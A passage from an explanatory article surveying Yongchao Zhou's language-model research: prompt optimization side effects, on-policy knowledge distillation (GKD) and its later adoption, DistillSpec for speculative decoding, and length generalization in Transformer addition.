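A prompt search can also worsen behavior that its score doesn't measure. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran three prompt optimizers on HotpotQA, a test whose questions require facts from more than one document. Accuracy rose by 21 to 34 points, but the new prompts made the model reason at length before answering. With a limit of 200 tokens (short pieces of text), between 14% and 47% of responses were cut off before giving an answer, which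 the accuracy score alone would not have revealed. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens solved the problem and increased accuracy further.

Prompts still don't transfer reliably between models. Zhou and colleagues found in 2022 that instructions chosen for InstructGPT worked poorly on the original GPT-3, and vice versa. In the chess tests, Lesort and colleagues tried 49 pairings of a prompt with a model other than the one it came from. Accuracy rose in 31 and fell in 16, and the prompt that produced the largest gain lowered accuracy on five of the seven other models. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) reports that in both of its tests, hand-written prompts did better on Claude Sonnet 4.6 than prompts GEPA had found using a DeepSeek model. A prompt therefore needs to be tested again after a change of model, and the search may have to be repeated.

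## Language-model papers of 2023 and 2024

Zhou's three papers with Rishabh Agarwal and other Google researchers are about training language models rather than prompting them. Two use knowledge distillation, and the third is about arithmetic.

### Learning from self-generated text

A language model generates text one token at a time, choosing each token based on the text so far. In the usual forms of knowledge distillation, the student model is trained on finished text from a person or from the teacher model. When the student is used, it has to continue its own text. If it makes a mistake that the teacher would never make, it has to continue from text unlike any in its training, and its next token is more likely to be wrong too.

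Agarwal and colleagues therefore let the student practice on its own text, which is what "on-policy" means. Their method, Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD), repeats three steps:

1. Give the student an input, such as a news article to summarize, and let it write an output.
2. Run the teacher over that output to get its probabilities for the next token at every position.
3. Adjust the student so that its own probabilities at those positions move closer to the teacher's.

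If the student begins a math solution with the wrong operation, the teacher gives that token a low probability, and step 3 makes the student less likely to write it again. The teacher's later probabilities also show how to continue after the mistake. The training minimizes this quantity:

L = (1 − λ) · E₁[ D(T, S) ] + λ · E₂[ D(T, S) ]

T and S are the teacher's and the student's next-token probabilities, and D measures how far apart they are. E₁ is the average over a fixed set of example texts, and E₂ is the average over texts the student has just generated. λ is the share of student-generated text, so λ = 0 gives ordinary distillation and λ = 1 gives fully on-policy distillation.

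There are several ways to measure D. The two basic ones add up a term for every possible next token c:

forward KL = Σ T(c) log( T(c) / S(c) )

reverse KL = Σ S(c) log( S(c) / T(c) )

Forward KL is high when the student assigns low probability to a token that the teacher considers likely. A small student trained to minimize it spreads its probability widely and sometimes writes things the teacher would not. Reverse KL is high when the student assigns high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, so minimizing it leads to safer but less varied text.

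The teacher in the main tests was T5-XL, a Google language model with about 3 billion parameters, and the students had between 77 million and 800 million. All the students first trained on example answers, because the method needs a student that can already write passable text. Averaged over the student sizes, on-policy training improved news summarization 2.1 times as much as standard distillation did, English-to-German translation 1.7 times as much, and grade-school math 1.9 times as much.

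These multiples compare improvements rather than final scores. In translation, the 250-million-parameter student started at 27.0 on a standard quality scale and the teacher scored 28, so the student had little room to improve. The data-efficiency result is more impressive, because on-policy training with 5% of the news articles and no human-written summaries beat standard distillation on the entire dataset with summaries.

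Generating text with the student slows training, and on the math problems it about doubled the compute required. The best choice of D also depended on the task. Forward KL worked well for math, while reverse KL was better for training a student to follow instructions in general. Instruction following improved modestly, by 2 and 1 percentage points on two collections of unfamiliar tasks.

### On-policy distillation in 2025 and 2026

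On-policy distillation has become a standard step in training language models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using it for six of Alibaba's smaller models, after they had first learned from text generated by teacher models. *On-Policy Distillation*, a widely cited post from the AI company Thinking Machines, quotes the Qwen results on AIME'24, a set of competition math problems. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, raised the score from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

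The difference is probably because reinforcement learning gives a single reward for a whole solution, while a teacher gives feedback on every token. Thinking Machines repeated the experiment on a similar model and went from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. The post estimates that reaching 70% with teacher-written examples would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation, but this relies on extrapolating from 400,000 examples to two million.

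In 2026 developers began using the method to combine several models into one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate experts in areas such as math, coding and following instructions, then having a single model learn from all of them using text it generates itself. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) notes that the teachers in such systems are usually no bigger than the student, only more specialized. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes merging two experts, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

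Some developers also combine the teacher's feedback with rewards for good results. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), MiMo-V2-Flash can do this. Agarwal and colleagues tried the same combination in 2023 to make a small model's summaries more faithful to the articles.

The 2023 GKD paper deserves only part of the credit for this. An earlier method, ImitKD, had already mixed text generated by the student model into the training data, and MiniLLM, by Gu and colleagues, appeared at about the same time as GKD. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) presents GKD as a representative version of the technique. The DeepSeek report instead cites Gu and colleagues and Thinking Machines when it introduces its merging step.

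Many current systems also simplify the original method. GKD compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, while the most common later version compares them only for the token the student chose, as *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

The method can fail when the student generates poor text. *Speculative Knowledge Distillation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which Agarwal co-authored, warns that such text is poor training material and that the teacher may evaluate it inaccurately. A stronger teacher does not always help, because *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that the two models need compatible ways of reasoning and that the teacher must have abilities the student has not already encountered in training. As a compromise, *Interpolated Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes generating the training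 text from a blend of student and teacher.

### DistillSpec and faster text generation

DistillSpec applies the same kind of training to speculative decoding, an existing technique for speeding up a large model. A small "draft" model writes a few tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all together. Generation with the large model is slow mainly because the computer has to read the model's parameters from memory for every token, so checking several tokens at once takes roughly as long as generating one.

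The large model accepts each drafted token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the token's probability under the large model and q is its probability under the draft model. At the first rejection, the large model discards the rest of the draft and supplies a replacement token, drawn to correct for the draft model's bias. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token. The resulting text has exactly the same probability distribution as text written by the large model alone.

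How much time this saves depends on how often the large model accepts a drafted token. If a is the chance of acceptance and g is the number of drafted tokens, the expected number of tokens per check is:

1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a)

Each check produces at least one token, which accounts for the 1. It produces a second if the large model accepts the first drafted token, a third if it accepts the first two, and so on. With four drafted tokens, raising a from 0.7 to 0.8 increases the yield from about 2.77 tokens to 3.36, or 21%. The formula assumes that acceptances are independent, which is only approximately true. The overall speed-up is the yield divided by 1 + cg, where c is the draft model's time per token as a fraction of the large model's.

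The acceptance rate is highest when the two models assign similar probabilities. Suppose the large model gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, while the draft model gives them 80% and 20%. The overlap is 60% plus 20%, so the large model accepts 80% of the drafted tokens. Zhou and colleagues increase this overlap by training the draft model to imitate the large one. They recommend training on text generated by the draft model, because it works about as well as text from the large model and takes much less computation to produce.

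Most of the tests paired T5-XL with a 77-million-parameter draft model. The table shows speeds relative to the large model alone when the draft model proposes seven tokens at a time and the models always choose the most probable token.

| Task | Ordinary draft model | Distilled draft model | Gain from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (very short news summaries) | 1.36× | 1.57× | 15% |
| CNN/Daily Mail (longer news summaries) | 2.07× | 2.53× | 22% |
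| WMT (English to German) | 2.36× | 2.46× | 4% |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 1.36× | 1.60× | 18% |
| LM1B (general text, with a smaller pair of models) | 2.52× | 2.72× | 8% |

The abstract's claim of "10–45% speedups over standard SD" (speculative decoding) is higher than these gains of 4% to 22%. Its figures appear to come from subtracting one speedup multiple from the other. On CNN/Daily Mail, for example, 2.53 minus 2.07 is 0.46, but 2.53 is 22% more than 2.07. The gain also depends on draft length. When each draft model uses the best of the three lengths tested, the gain on XSum and GSM8K falls to about 12%.

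These savings are still useful because the large model's output does not change and systems that already use speculative decoding need only a new draft model. A draft model distilled on GSM8K also raised the average speedup on 23 unfamiliar reasoning tasks from 1.93× to 2.21×.

In the abstract, Zhou and colleagues also report a six- to tenfold reduction in waiting time. To achieve this, they first distilled a large model into a smaller one, which then checked the drafts. Quality barely changed on XSum and rose slightly on GSM8K, but the output no longer had to match that of the original large model.

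Surprisingly, the distillation recipes that most improved the draft model's own summaries or math answers often gave smaller speedups. A draft model needs to predict the large model's next token, even when that token is wrong, and this is a different skill from doing the task well.

### Adding longer numbers

The third paper with Agarwal is about the Transformer, the network design behind most language models. Zhou and colleagues trained small Transformers from scratch to add two numbers of up to 40 digits, then tested them on numbers of up to 100 digits. A network that had learned the procedure taught in school should be able to add the longer numbers too, while one that had learned shortcuts would fail.

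The hard part is finding the right pair of digits to add. Adding two digits and a carry involves only a few possible cases, and errors were about as common without a carry as with one. The successful recipe had four parts:

- **Reversed digits.** The model writes the units first, so each new digit depends only on two digits and the previous carry. In the usual order, the first digit can depend on a carry from the far end of the number.
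- **Index hints.** A label before each digit marks its place, so that 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1 (before the reversal). The model can then match digits by their labels.
- **FIRE position encoding.** A Transformer needs a signal for where each token stands. FIRE is a small learned function of the distance between two tokens, scaled to the length of the text so far.
- **Randomized positions.** During training, the position numbers come from a range larger than the text needs, so the high numbers in a long sum are not new to the model.

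The best of ten runs got over 98% of 100-digit sums exactly right, at 2.5 times the training length. The best earlier method, by H. Zhou and colleagues, who had also introduced the index hints, reached 1.5 times. Longer training examples were essential. Models trained on up to 10 digits did not get beyond 10, even with four times as many examples. Models trained on up to 20 digits generalized to 25, and those trained on up to 30 generalized to 45. Making the models larger did not reliably help.

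Zhou and colleagues conclude that nothing inherent in the Transformer prevents it from handling longer inputs. One successful run is enough to show this for 100 digits, but the model used index hints, and without them every position encoding they tried failed on longer numbers. There were also only 102 hint symbols, which leaves almost no room for numbers longer than those in the test.

The "not robustly" in the paper's title refers to differences between training runs. Ten runs used the same data in the same order but different random starting parameters. All ten learned to add numbers of up to 40 digits perfectly, but their accuracy on longer numbers varied widely, and two got almost no 100-digit sums right. Changing only the order of the training data also made a large difference, although some starting parameters worked well with any order. Standard techniques for stabilizing training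 helped only a little. A developer therefore cannot tell from the training error which run has learned a general procedure and has to test each one on longer inputs.

Later work supports this finding. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that addition models from different runs fall into two clusters by accuracy, one of successes and one of failures, so the average over runs can be a result that hardly any single run produces. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), models learned addition on up to 16 digits alongside related tasks on up to 32. Some could then add numbers with up to 32 digits, but results varied greatly across five runs that differed only in their starting parameters. Accuracy beyond 32 digits remained low.

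It is still only partly clear why Transformers struggle with inputs longer than those they were trained on. In *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, Li, Boduljak and Jensen Zhou of Oxford (not Yongchao Zhou) found in 2025 that the outputs of a Transformer's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, vary less as the input grows. Rescaling those outputs improved accuracy on long inputs in two simple lookup tasks but did not remove the problem. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) argues that the usual formulas for predicting a model's error from its size and data do not predict success on longer inputs, so a separate theory is needed.

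### Other and later papers

Zhou was also the fifth of nine authors on a paper about identifying the risks of language-model agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email or a command line. The paper appeared at ICLR 2024, a major machine-learning conference.

Searches found no paper by Zhou that first appeared after February 2024, and ML Anthology lists none, though a newer one could still exist.
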